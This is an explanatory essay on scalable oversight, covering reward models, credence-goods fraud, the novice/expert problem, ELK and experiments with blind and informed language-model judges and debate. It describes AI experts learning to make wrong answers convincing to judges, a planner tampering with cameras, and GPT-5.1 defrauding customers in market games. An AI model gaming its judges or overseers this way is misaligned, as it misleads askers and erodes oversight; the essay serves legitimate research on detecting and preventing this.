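# The knowledge gap between asker and expert in AI oversight

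## The asker, the expert and the reward

An expert who answers a question usually knows more about the subject than the person who judges the answer. This does little harm as long as the expert wants to help. It becomes a problem when the judgment determines the expert's reward, because an answer can then be rewarded merely for sounding right. Developers train AI language models in a similar way. A model answers, a person or another model scores the answer, and the score changes how the model answers in future. The more the models know that their judges don't, the weaker a high score is as evidence that an answer is true. AI safety researchers call this problem scalable oversight.

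Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the written version of a 2019 talk by the research group's president and founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, describes someone who wears glasses and wonders whether to have laser eye surgery. Expert A says no, because the risk of complications outweighs the possible benefits. Expert B says yes, because over ten years the surgery will pay for itself in avoided costs and saved time. Each expert cares only about the score the answer gets, which might be money for a human expert and would be a reward signal for a machine learning system. The person asking knows too little about the surgery, or about A and B, to tell which of them to reward.

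The asker is the person who wants the answer and on whose behalf someone rewards it. The expert is the person or AI system that answers and knows more about the matter than the asker. The judge scores the answer, and the reward is what the expert receives as a result of the score. In the surgery example the asker is also the judge, but they are often different people. An AI company, for instance, may hire judges who will never use the answers they score. The knowledge gap is what the expert knows or can work out but the judge does not know and cannot work out.

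Stuhlmüller started by assuming that experts want only a score. He told his audience that he chose this assumption because it covers both people and machines, and that one would probably have to assume more about real experts in the end. His problem was to arrange the incentives so that experts who are indifferent to the asker end up as helpful as experts who care.

### How a judge's scores train a language model

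A language model writes by assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and drawing from them, so it can give many different answers to one question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect two or more of these answers and ask a person which is better. Training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so the developers use the human choices to train a second model, the reward model, that predicts them. It gives each answer a number, *r*. In the usual formulation the predicted chance that the judge prefers answer A to answer B is

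1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The chance is 50% if the two numbers are equal and about 73% if A's is one point higher. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the judges' choices.

The language model then answers a new batch of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many times. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because the reward model's predictions are least reliable on answers unlike those the judges saw.

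Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human judge with a language model. The model reads the question and the candidate answers, often with a set of written principles, and chooses between the answers. The rest of the training process can stay the same, though some developers drop the reward model and use the judging model's scores directly. Model judges are cheap and fast, but they have knowledge gaps of their own.

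In both versions the truth about laser surgery can affect the training only through the judge's choices, so the training can't distinguish an error that judges make consistently from a preference. Suppose judges prefer Expert B's answer 73 times in 100 because the sum about avoided costs sounds concrete. The reward model will learn to score that answer about a point higher, whether or not the surgery is a good idea, and the language model will learn to produce more answers like it.

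### Why the asker cannot simply check

For some tasks none of this matters much, because anyone can see whether the expert succeeded. Ought calls these closed tasks. For example, one can find out who won a game of Go by counting the territory on the board, or whether a company's revenue rose by looking at the figure. In an open-ended task, such as designing a great board game or raising the value that a company creates for society, much of the work is figuring out what success would be.

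In an example from the talk, convincing Bob to buy a book is a closed task, since he either pays or he doesn't. Finding a book that will help Bob is open-ended, because it depends on what he needs and which kinds of help he would want. A judge's score turns an open-ended task into something close to a closed one. The asker wants a helpful answer, but nobody can measure helpfulness directly. The expert's reward depends on getting the judge to choose the answer, which anybody can record.

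In 2019 Stuhlmüller said that machine learning worked only where developers had a clean metric or quick feedback. RLHF and RLAIF have since extended it well into open-ended work by using a judge's verdict as the metric. That verdict is a proxy, so his worry about proxies applies to these methods too. His example was Facebook's news feed, which he said optimised for time spent on the page because it had no measure of what was valuable to the reader.

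Waiting to see how things turn out often takes too long to help the asker. The consequences of a decision can take years to appear, and by then it may be hard to tell what they prove. Someone who is content with the surgery ten years later still does not know how those years would have gone with glasses. Training a language model requires scores much sooner than that.

The asker's other option is to examine the expert's reasoning instead of the outcome. This is difficult because people consult experts for knowledge, context or capacity that they lack themselves. A person who could follow every step of an eye surgeon's reasoning and spot the weak one would hardly need to consult the surgeon. Good and bad answers to open-ended questions can also differ in ways too subtle for an outsider to notice. Ought proposed splitting the surgery question into smaller questions whose answers the asker can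 check.

### Mechanics, surgeons and taxi drivers

Economists had studied a similar problem for decades. In 1970, Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give the examples of clothes, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and wine, which the buyer learns about by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality remains costly to judge even after the purchase. Repairs are the standard example. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, attribute the problem to customers who cannot assess what service they need and sellers who both diagnose the need and supply the service. Sellers do both because combining them is cheaper. An eye clinic is in this position when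 it advises a patient to have surgery that it would perform itself.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three kinds of fraud that follow from this. The seller can provide too little (undertreatment), provide more than the problem requires (overtreatment), or provide the cheap service and bill for the expensive one (overcharging). The paper cites a Swiss finding that an average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. That fits the theory, although doctors' families may differ from other people in more than their knowledge of medicine. Chiu and Karni report a field experiment with taxis in Athens that comes closer to isolating the effect of the knowledge gap. Drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the best route on significantly longer detours.

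A small model shows how much the gap can cost. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) uses a standard version in which four experts compete for four customers. Each customer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and a cure is worth 10. The expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and cures either problem; the cheap one costs 2 and cures only the small problem. With no rules, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher of his two prices. Customers foresee this, so competition drives that price down to 3, and everyone with a big problem goes uncured. Total income is 12. If customers can verify which treatment they received, the predicted prices are 3 and 7. The expert then earns a profit of 1 on either treatment, so he has no reason to misdiagnose, and total income doubles to 24. It also reaches 24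 if experts are liable for curing the problem, though they still overcharge.

The remedy works because of how experts are paid, and it is fragile. Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that prices keep experts honest when customers are alike, customers who accept a diagnosis are in effect committed to the treatment, and either verification or liability is in place. Chiu and Karni let customers differ in how much they mind waiting or seeking a second opinion, and find no equilibrium without fraud. Liu and Moriya (2025), in *Search in Credence Goods Markets*, restore honesty in a market where different experts suit different customers and consulting another expert is easy enough.

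Erlei and Meub had copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, play both expert and customer in this market. Without instructions to care about anyone else's payoff, the model in the expert's role set out to defraud customers whenever the rules allowed it, even over sixteen rounds of repeated dealing. Instructions to care about others removed nearly all the dishonesty in single-round games. In earlier experiments, reported in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) found that markets of human experts and customers did better than markets of models when experts were not liable, partly because people were more honest than the theory of self-interest predicts. The models in these studies read the payoffs in a prompt, so the results are only indirect evidence of what a model would learn from a judge's scores in training. They do suggest that a model can't be relied on to show, without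 being asked, the decency that many human markets depend on.

Even a customer at a garage has one advantage over the person with the glasses: he can see whether the car runs.

### Choosing between two experts

Philosophers have asked what the person in the middle is entitled to believe. In Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has no opinions of his own in the field that he could use to decide between them. Can he be justified in trusting one more than the other? Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

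- the arguments the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from further experts
- appraisals of the two by people qualified to rate them, including credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' past track records

Arguments help a novice less than one might hope, because many of the premises will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice can still notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves objections standing, and may reasonably take this as a sign of greater expertise. Goldman is cautious about this sign because practised debaters can look better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's remark that an expert's demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for demeanour. Training a model on a judge's scores could similarly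 reward it for seeming expert.

Counting how many experts agree can mislead when some of them only repeat what others say. Suppose an expert would endorse a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. Her endorsement then doubles the odds that the claim is true. A second expert of equal quality who reached the same view independently doubles them again. But a disciple who repeats whatever the first expert believes would have agreed with her whether the claim was true or false, so his endorsement leaves the odds unchanged. Goldman argues that a second person's agreement adds support only if he is more likely to follow the first when she is right than when she is wrong. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes the general principle that Goldman draws from this and argues that the formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. The conclusion about the pure disciple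 still seems sound, and it is a reason to be wary when several copies of one language model agree.

As evidence of bias, Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such evidence does not help the person with the glasses, because Experts A and B have the same interest, the score.

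Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. Anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. For example, an ordinary resident of Santa Fe cannot calculate whether there will be a solar eclipse there on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the town on that day will be able to see whether one occurs. An expert who is repeatedly right about such claims has shown the novice that she knows something. This depends on outcomes that arrive in time and are easy to interpret, and open-ended questions tend not to have them. Goldman calls his conclusion mixed.

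A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, says the novice can assess either the issue himself or the people who testify about it. Goldman chooses the second option, because the experts' training gives them an advantage on the issue that the novice cannot match. Goldman's novice takes the testimony as he finds it, but Stuhlmüller's asker can influence what the experts will say by deciding what earns a reward.

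### From human experts to more capable AI

A person asking questions of an AI system that knows more than they do is in roughly the same position as a patient with a surgeon, but the reward matters more with the AI system. A surgeon's honesty was mostly formed before any particular patient paid her, and colleagues, courts and her own conscience also hold her to it. A language model's habits of answering come partly from the scores that judges give its answers. If a judge gives a persuasive mistake a high score, the model becomes more likely to make the same mistake for the next asker.

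Rewards set by a judge who knows less than the expert favour the helpful answer only if that answer earns at least as much, on average, as anything else the expert could have said. A judge who picks the better answer nine times out of ten can still fail this test if its mistakes follow a pattern, because an expert rewarded only for its score has a strong incentive to find the pattern and use it.

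## What a reward teaches when the judge cannot check the answer

A judge can make fewer hasty mistakes by taking more care, but other mistakes come from missing information. The person with the glasses can read Expert B's advice ten times without finding out how often laser surgery goes wrong at B's clinic, because the advice doesn't include the clinic's records. Mistakes like this recur on every similar question, however patient or intelligent the judge is.

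### When right and wrong answers look alike

The truth of an answer can affect the reward only through the judge's score, which he bases on what he sees and what he already believes. Suppose an expert writes that one operation in 200 at her clinic leads to serious complications. The clinic's records might show that rate, or they might show one in 20. A judge who has not read the records sees the same sentence and has the same beliefs about surgery in both cases, so he gives it the same score.

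The point carries over to averages. If right and wrong answers come in the same mix of wordings, lengths and tones, they earn the same expected reward under any scoring rule the judge could adopt. Information theorists call the general limit the data-processing inequality. Let T stand for whether the answer is right, S for everything the judge has to go on, and R for the score. When T can influence R only through S,

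I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If S looks the same for right and wrong answers, I(T; S) is zero and I(T; R) must be zero too. A cleverer judge gets more out of S, but never more than S contains.

Right and wrong answers usually differ in some way the judge can see. Suppose that 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong answers contain a specific figure, and that the judge has no other clue. If he accepts only the answers with a figure, and all of them, he accepts right answers ten percentage points more often than wrong ones, and no other rule does better. Even that small advantage disappears if the expert learns to put a figure in every answer.

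The judge's prior beliefs and taste still affect scores when the truth does not. A judge who expects surgery to be dangerous will favour answers that advise against it, and one who likes arithmetic will favour Expert B. In the earlier example, a concrete-sounding sum raised the reward model's score by about one point. If the same judges choose a right answer over a wrong one only 55 times in 100, the same formula shows that being right raises the score by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points. Assuming the two effects add up, a wrong answer with a concrete-sounding sum would beat a right answer without one about 69 times in 100.

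If the judge rewards right and wrong answers equally, training favors neither, and a model that was honest to begin with may stay honest. Training pushes a model away from the truth when wrong answers please the judge more, or when they please him as much and take less work.

### What raises the acceptance rate

Often the judge either accepts or rejects an answer. The expert's reward is then the share of its answers that the judge accepts. That share depends on the expert's accuracy, the share of right answers the judge accepts, and the share of wrong answers the judge accepts (the judge's false positive rate).

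acceptance rate = accuracy × acceptance of right answers + (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate

In an invented example, an expert is right half the time, and a judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. The judge therefore accepts 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 70% = 75% of all answers. The table shows how much different improvements would raise that rate.

| Change in the expert | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted |
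|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Every answer is right | 100% | 80% | none given | 80% |
| Every right answer convinces the judge | 50% | 100% | 70% | 85% |
| Every wrong answer convinces the judge | 50% | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Every answer convinces the judge | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In this example, half of the expert's answers are wrong, and the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, so it accepts 75% overall. Perfect accuracy would raise the overall rate by five percentage points, while making every wrong answer convincing would raise it by fifteen. Each extra point of accuracy adds a tenth of a point, because the judge accepts right answers only ten points more often than wrong ones. Each extra point on the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers accepted, adds half a point, because half the answers are wrong. Raising that rate from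 70% to 80% therefore increases overall acceptance as much as perfect accuracy would.

When the judge accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, the expert earns less reward as it becomes more accurate. For example, if the judge accepts every wrong answer and 80% of right ones, an expert that is right half the time convinces the judge 90% of the time. If the expert became perfectly accurate but its right answers were no more convincing than before, that rate would fall to 80%.

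The formula does not account for how hard each improvement is to learn. Persuasion may well be easier, because a confident tone might help with questions about both eye surgery and tax, while learning the truth about eye surgery does not help much with tax. But an expert that is already right 95% of the time would gain only 1.5 points by making its remaining errors convincing. The incentive to disguise errors is greatest on questions where the expert often fails.

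### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, coined the term "informed oversight" for the problem of ensuring that whoever rewards an agent knows what the agent knows about the quality of its own action. *Informed oversight*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, gives a formal version. An overseer wants an agent to choose the answer y with the highest true value, U(y), but can only set the reward to an estimate of that value. Maximising the estimate amounts to maximising U if the estimate is efficient relative to the agent, which roughly means that the agent can't predict whether the overseer's estimate will be too high or too low.

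If an expert can't predict whether the judge will score an answer too high or too low, its best plan is still to give the best answer, however large the judge's errors are. But if the expert knows that the judge adds a point to any answer containing a cost calculation, it will include one whenever doing so makes the answer worse by less than a point.

Even a very intelligent overseer can make predictable errors when she lacks a relevant fact that the model has. For example, a model asked for an original story might copy passages from an obscure book. A reader much cleverer than the model will still praise the story's originality if she has never come across the book and has no time to search every library.

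She could reward only actions whose benefits she can foresee herself. That would protect her from some deceptions, but it would also remove most of the reason for consulting an expert.

Requiring the judge to know what the expert knows need not be self-defeating, because the judge needs only the knowledge that bears on this answer, and only after the expert has found the answer. An expert can spend weeks finding the one relevant page in a library, which the judge can then read in a minute. But the expert chooses which page to hand over and may have a reason to hand over a different one.

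### Eliciting latent knowledge

In some cases only the AI system has the missing knowledge. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report published by ARC, describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning algorithm that looks for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so the predicted video looks fine whatever happens in the room. The model's internal workings may still represent the tampering.

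Scott Alexander's blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) explains the report through its main example, an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch through a camera and reward the AI whenever the diamond appears to be there. The AI would earn the same reward if a photograph of the diamond were taped over the lens. To find out what really happened, the developers train an additional component, the reporter, which can access the AI's internal workings and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

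The developers hope for a direct translator, a reporter that puts what the system has worked out into human terms. They may instead get a human simulator, which answers with whatever a person watching the screen would believe. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the simulator correctly translates the observations into the human's model of the world and then makes the inferences a human would make. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning a mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

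Training may not distinguish between the two reporters. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and get every label right. Both reporters then match all 10,000 labels, so their scores give no basis for choosing between them. Now suppose a taped photograph fooled the labellers in ten of the videos. The direct translator contradicts those ten labels and loses marks, while the human simulator reproduces them and gets a perfect score. Honest answers therefore score no better than the simulator's, and they score worse whenever the labellers make a mistake.

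Christiano and colleagues examined about a dozen remedies, but none fully satisfied them. Three of the remedies Astral Codex Ten describes show why the problem is hard.

One approach is to have a better-informed person do the labelling. She stages thefts herself, so she knows where the diamond is even when the camera shows otherwise. A reporter that only repeats what an ordinary viewer would think gets those cases wrong. ARC objects that the reporter could learn to anticipate the tricks she is likely to try. It would then fail only on tricks she could not think of, which no label covers.

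Another remedy is to penalise complexity. The guarding system has already located the diamond, so passing the result on might seem simpler than simulating a person's reasoning. ARC replied that translation could also become very complicated. If the system represented the world atom by atom, a reporter would have to work out which atoms make up the diamond. Once translation became more complex than simulation, the penalty would favour the simulator.

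The last of the three resembles a test for a dishonest interpreter, in which an employer plays him a recording in a language he doesn't speak to see whether he "translates" it anyway. Similarly, developers could replace the guarding system with one that works quite differently and penalise a reporter whose answers don't get worse. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a related proposal from its competition for new ideas. It involves constructing two worlds that produce identical observations, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it. The human simulator answers identically in both, so the proposal rewards reporters that are sensitive to the difference. But a reporter could vary its answers for reasons that have nothing to do with the diamond, so sensitivity alone would not be enough.

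ARC was looking for methods that would hold up in the worst case, so many readers will find its scenarios far-fetched. Its researchers admitted that some of their objections were speculative. In an ordinary vault, a second camera or a guard sent in to look would settle the matter. The report's argument applies only to facts that stay hidden after people have taken every such precaution they can. It shows that the labels don't rule out a human simulator, not that training would produce one.

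Later experiments give some reason for hope. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then fitted linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes usually recovered what the model knew, regardless of what it answered. This is compatible with the data-processing inequality, because a probe gives the overseer information that the answer doesn't contain. But the researchers had created the errors and knew the correct answers, so they could check the probes. It is harder to tell whether a probe works when nobody knows the answers.

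### The same judge with and without the source

If the argument so far is right, a judge without the relevant source will do badly however capable it is. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this on seven public datasets by having the same language model judge the same answers twice. As the blind judge, it saw the answer and, on some datasets, the question. As the informed judge, it also saw the material the answer had to agree with, such as a news article or a set of retrieved passages. The rest of the prompt was the same.

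In one example, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and answered that it could not determine the cost from them. The blind judge found nothing wrong with this answer in three separate runs. When shown the passages, the judge pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and possibly as much as $500. The answer would have been right if the passages had contained no cost information, so nothing in its wording could reveal the error. A reward from this blind judge would teach an expert that a cautious refusal will always be accepted.

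The cleanest comparison used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven fact-checking datasets in which people had marked whether a document supported each claim. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone. Random guessing scores 0.5. Across Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17, blind judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 and informed judges 0.775 to 0.795. The lowest informed score was 0.188 above the highest blind score, while paying for a more capable model hardly helped.

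In the acceptance formula, the expert gains from each extra point of accuracy by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. That difference equals twice the judge's balanced accuracy minus one. It is 0.13 to 0.17 points for the blind judges, close to the 0.1 in the invented case, and 0.55 to 0.59 for the informed judges. Showing the judge the document therefore made accuracy three to four times as rewarding. The wrong claims in the collection did not come from an expert trained to fool these judges, so the blind judges' small advantage over chance might disappear against an expert who was.

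Checking the answer more closely did not make up for the missing source. Kumar and colleagues gave the blind judge a tool that looked for contradictions between an answer's own statements, and tested it on RAGTruth, a dataset of AI answers in which people had marked the errors. With the tool, the judge found 30% of the marked errors, down from 65%. The answers were mostly internally consistent and contradicted only their sources. Across four of the datasets, access to the source helped most with errors whose evidence was entirely outside the answer, and on average slightly reduced detection when all the evidence was in the answer itself.

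The judge also didn't need much of the source. On 166 of the RAGTruth answers, it found 93% of the marked errors when it had the whole source and 91% when it had only the three source sentences nearest each claim, which made up 11% of the text. With only those sentences, it raised somewhat more false alarms, 3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36, and missed the researchers' target. The sentences do have to come from the right source. When the judge was given a document of similar length from another question, it flagged far more text, and false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Some of the extra flags marked real errors, apparently by luck.

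The source didn't always help. It made almost no difference on long-document summarisation, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.689 to 0.700, perhaps because the judge couldn't use so much text. In translation out of English, the share of errors found was 7 to 11 points lower with the source than without it.

The study's results warrant some caution. All three researchers work at a company, Hosho, and they recorded their predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot yet confirm when the predictions were made. Of the 81 predictions they tested, only 32 met the bar set in advance, though 50 got the direction right. Most of the numerical predictions they derived from theory failed. On some datasets, another language model decided whether a complaint matched a marked error, and no person checked those decisions. The LLM-AggreFact result avoids that problem because the judge's verdicts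 can be compared directly with human labels. The gap between blind and informed judges is among the better supported findings because it appeared with all three models and in each of the eleven fact-checking datasets.

### What the judge would have answered

A judge can also lack knowledge when no document is missing. An accounting question may contain all the facts needed to solve it, but a judge who doesn't know the accounting rules will still struggle to grade the solution. The data-processing inequality is less of a barrier here than when a document is missing, because a more able judge could work out the answer from the same text. But for the judge actually doing the scoring, the result may be much the same.

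Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues studied this kind of gap in *No Free Labels* (2025). Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the 1,200 answers correct or incorrect. Five of the models then served as judges. In one task they saw a correct and an incorrect answer side by side and had to choose the correct one.

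The researchers already knew which questions each judge could answer for itself. They measured agreement with the human experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, agreement depended heavily on whether it had answered the question correctly and on what it saw as a reference:

| What GPT-4o saw besides the two answers | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
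|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| A reference answer written by a person | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Questions that a model gets wrong are probably harder for other reasons too, which could explain part of the drop in agreement from 0.78 to 0.30, but not why a correct reference raised it to 0.83 on the same questions. Letting the judge consult its own answer made its judgments worse when that answer was wrong, so schemes in which the judge answers first may have the same problem. Without a reference, a different model, Phi-4, did no better than chance at judging the questions it had got wrong.

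The judges also accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves. An expert trained on such scores could raise its reward by learning what the judge believes, as the human simulator does in ARC's example. The models in this experiment date from 2024. Newer ones would answer more of the questions correctly, but the problem returns whenever the expert can answer questions that the judge can't.

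Kumar and colleagues found a further hint that prior beliefs affect the judge's verdict. On factual questions from the HaluEval dataset, the blind judge flagged 54% of correct answers as wrong when its prompt included the question, but only 20% when it included the answer alone. The question may have prompted the judge to form its own answer and mark down anything different. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

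Reference answers are sometimes a poor substitute for the source. Krumdick and colleagues found that a slightly wrong reference could be worse than none, and that 15 of the 40 references supplied with the existing benchmark questions were incorrect or badly reasoned. Even a correct reference can mislead if a question has many good answers. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge of news summaries one good human-written summary instead of the article, its balanced accuracy was 0.552, no better than the blind judge's 0.565. Its accuracy was 0.769 with the article alone, but 0.618 with both the article and the reference summary. The judge apparently treated sentences as errors because the reference left them out. On the HaluEval questions, which have a single correct answer, a reference worked better than the supporting text.

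### Revising an answer on a blind judge's advice

A judge can make answers worse even when its verdicts aren't used for training. Many AI systems pass a judge's comments back to the model that wrote the answer and ask it to revise. Kumar and colleagues did this with 1,080 responses to instructions containing requirements that a program could check, such as length or keywords. The responses met 84% of the requirements before revision and 70% after one round of revision based on the blind judge's comments. The figure was 87% when the model was told to revise without any comments, and 88% when it revised using an informed judge's comments.

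The blind judge's comments led the model to fix 90 unmet requirements and break 331 that it had already met. It broke 185 of these because the judge had wrongly complained about them, and the other 146 as a side effect of changes elsewhere. On a subset of 300 responses, the researchers repeated the cycle three times, and the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

This was an extreme form of blindness, since the judge had not seen the instruction at all. In a follow-up on the same subset, the judge saw the user's request without its specific requirements, as might happen if a developer had put them in a separate set of instructions. Revision still lowered the share of requirements met by eight percentage points. On the HaluEval questions, the blind judge saw the question and lacked only the supporting text. Correct answers fell by 3.7 points when the model revised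 with the judge's comments and by 3.0 points when it revised without any, so most of the loss may have come from asking for a revision at all.

Access to the material did not guarantee useful advice either. On arithmetic problems, comments from a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge that had the material made the model's results slightly worse, because most of the judge's complaints were wrong. On all three datasets, advice from Claude Haiku 4.5 improved the results when the judge had the material and lowered them when it did not.

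## Testing with a hidden text, and how far it stands in for a more capable AI

Kumar and colleagues could tell how much their blind judge missed because they had the sources and the correct labels, which an asker with a real question lacks. Before relying on a way of rewarding experts, the asker can test it on practice questions whose answers somebody knows but the judge doesn't. One easy way to make such questions is to show a text to the experts but not to the judge.

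### How to build the test

Ought was using this method when Stuhlmüller gave his talk in 2019. His example was Project Habakkuk, a British plan from the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice. The experts read the Wikipedia article about it. The judge, who has never heard of the project and isn't allowed to read the article, has to work out which of two answers is right, one claiming that the ship was feasible and the other that it wasn't. People wrote the answers in Ought's experiments, but Stuhlmüller asked his audience to imagine them as two samples from a language model, with the judge's choice as the reward signal.

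The text has to contain something the judge can't guess. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used three collections of questions and hid the accompanying articles from the judge. They note that the judge needs the long articles in QuALITY but may manage without the ones in BoolQ, which are short and make experiments quicker. The third collection adds explanatory articles to very difficult questions from GPQA.

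The experimenters must then decide what the judge sees. In Kenton and colleagues' tests, the judge saw the question, two possible answers and the experts' arguments, but not the experts' private reasoning. The experts could quote the article, and a program checked that each quotation appeared in it. Experimenters must also limit the length of the arguments, since an expert with unlimited space could paste in the whole article and close the knowledge gap.

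Ground truth comes from people who have read the text. For simplicity, Ought began with questions that have clear right and wrong answers, and planned to move later to questions about what people ought to do. Kenton and colleagues took multiple-choice questions and kept the correct option and one random wrong option, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. The labels need checking, because Krumdick and colleagues found many faulty reference answers in an existing benchmark. The labels also reflect only what the text supports. If the Wikipedia article is wrong about the strength of frozen wood pulp, the judge in the Habakkuk example scores a point for repeating the mistake. This is acceptable when the test is whether the judge can recover what the experts know.

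### The floor, the ceiling and the share of the gap recovered

A judge who picks the right answer after hearing the experts may have known it already. To find out, the experimenters have the judge answer with only the question and the options. If this baseline score is well above chance, either the judge already knew something or the wording of the options gives the answer away. This check is especially important when the judge is a language model, because its training data may include the hidden article.

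Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured the starting point differently, by asking each judge for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100 before showing any arguments, then asking again afterwards. This shows which judges changed their minds and in which direction, though a judge who has just committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life, and they arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. One group of human judges was right 41.3% of the time before hearing a debate. Another group, which questioned a single expert instead, was right 51.3% of the time beforehand. Assuming that both groups started at 50% would have overstated the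 first group's accuracy by almost nine points.

The problem with the language models was their prior knowledge. When the researchers gave them no false beliefs to start from, GPT-5.2 was right 84.9% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 85.3% before reading any debate. Topics that are obscure to people are evidently familiar to these models, so there was little knowledge gap left to close.

The ceiling is the score of the same judge with the full text. It is usually below 100%, because readers with the article in front of them still make mistakes. Together the two scores show how much of the distance a method covers:

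performance gap recovered = (score with the method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If judges score 50% alone, 90% with the text and 74% after hearing the experts, the method has recovered (74 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 24/40, or 60% of the gap. If they scored 45% after hearing the experts, the figure would be −12.5%, so they would have done better to ignore the experts.

The ratio is easy to get wrong. Suppose the experimenters assumed a floor of 50% without measuring it, when their judges would have scored 62% unaided. The method then recovered 12/28 of the gap, or 43%, and the rest of the reported 60% was prior knowledge. Small samples also make the ratio imprecise. Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions per task. With one judgment on each, a score of 74% has a margin of error of about 7.6 points, so the share recovered could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 79%, even if the floor and ceiling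 were known exactly. When the floor is close to the ceiling, the ratio means almost nothing. Between a floor of 85% and a ceiling of 90%, four extra right answers in 200 would count as 40% of the gap.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes the judge makes. Suppose an expert argues for the right answer half the time and for the wrong answer the other half. A judge with 74% accuracy might accept 74% of the right answers and 26% of the wrong ones, or 98% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. In the second case, training the expert on these judgments would reward half of its false arguments from the start. Anyone planning such training should therefore report the false positive rate alongside the share of the gap recovered.

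### Pixels, stories and sandwiches

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate as a safety method, reports an earlier experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only a few pixels of each image. Two agents saw the whole image, claimed different digits, and took turns revealing pixels to support their claims. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels revealed in a debate. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. In both versions, debate closed a little over 70% of the gap between the judge's accuracy with random pixels and 100%.

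The dishonest agent in this game could choose which pixels to show but couldn't change their colour. Verifying quotations constrains a dishonest expert in the same way. He can quote the one encouraging sentence about Project Habakkuk and leave out the sentence after it, but he can't make one up.

Researchers have often taken their texts from QuALITY, a dataset that Pang and colleagues published in 2021. Its passages are about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the people who wrote the questions had read the whole passage. People given very little time to search the passage could answer only about half of the questions. The dataset suits this kind of test well because a judge can't easily answer without the text, and a few seconds with it don't help much. Readers with enough time answered 93.5% correctly, so a judge who lacks the text has a lot of room to improve.

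In 2021, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested a different arrangement, later known as sandwiching, in which the AI system knows more than a group of non-experts but less than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get expert-level answers from the system using the method being tested, and the experts check how close they came. No text has to be hidden from the non-experts, because they really do lack the experts' knowledge.

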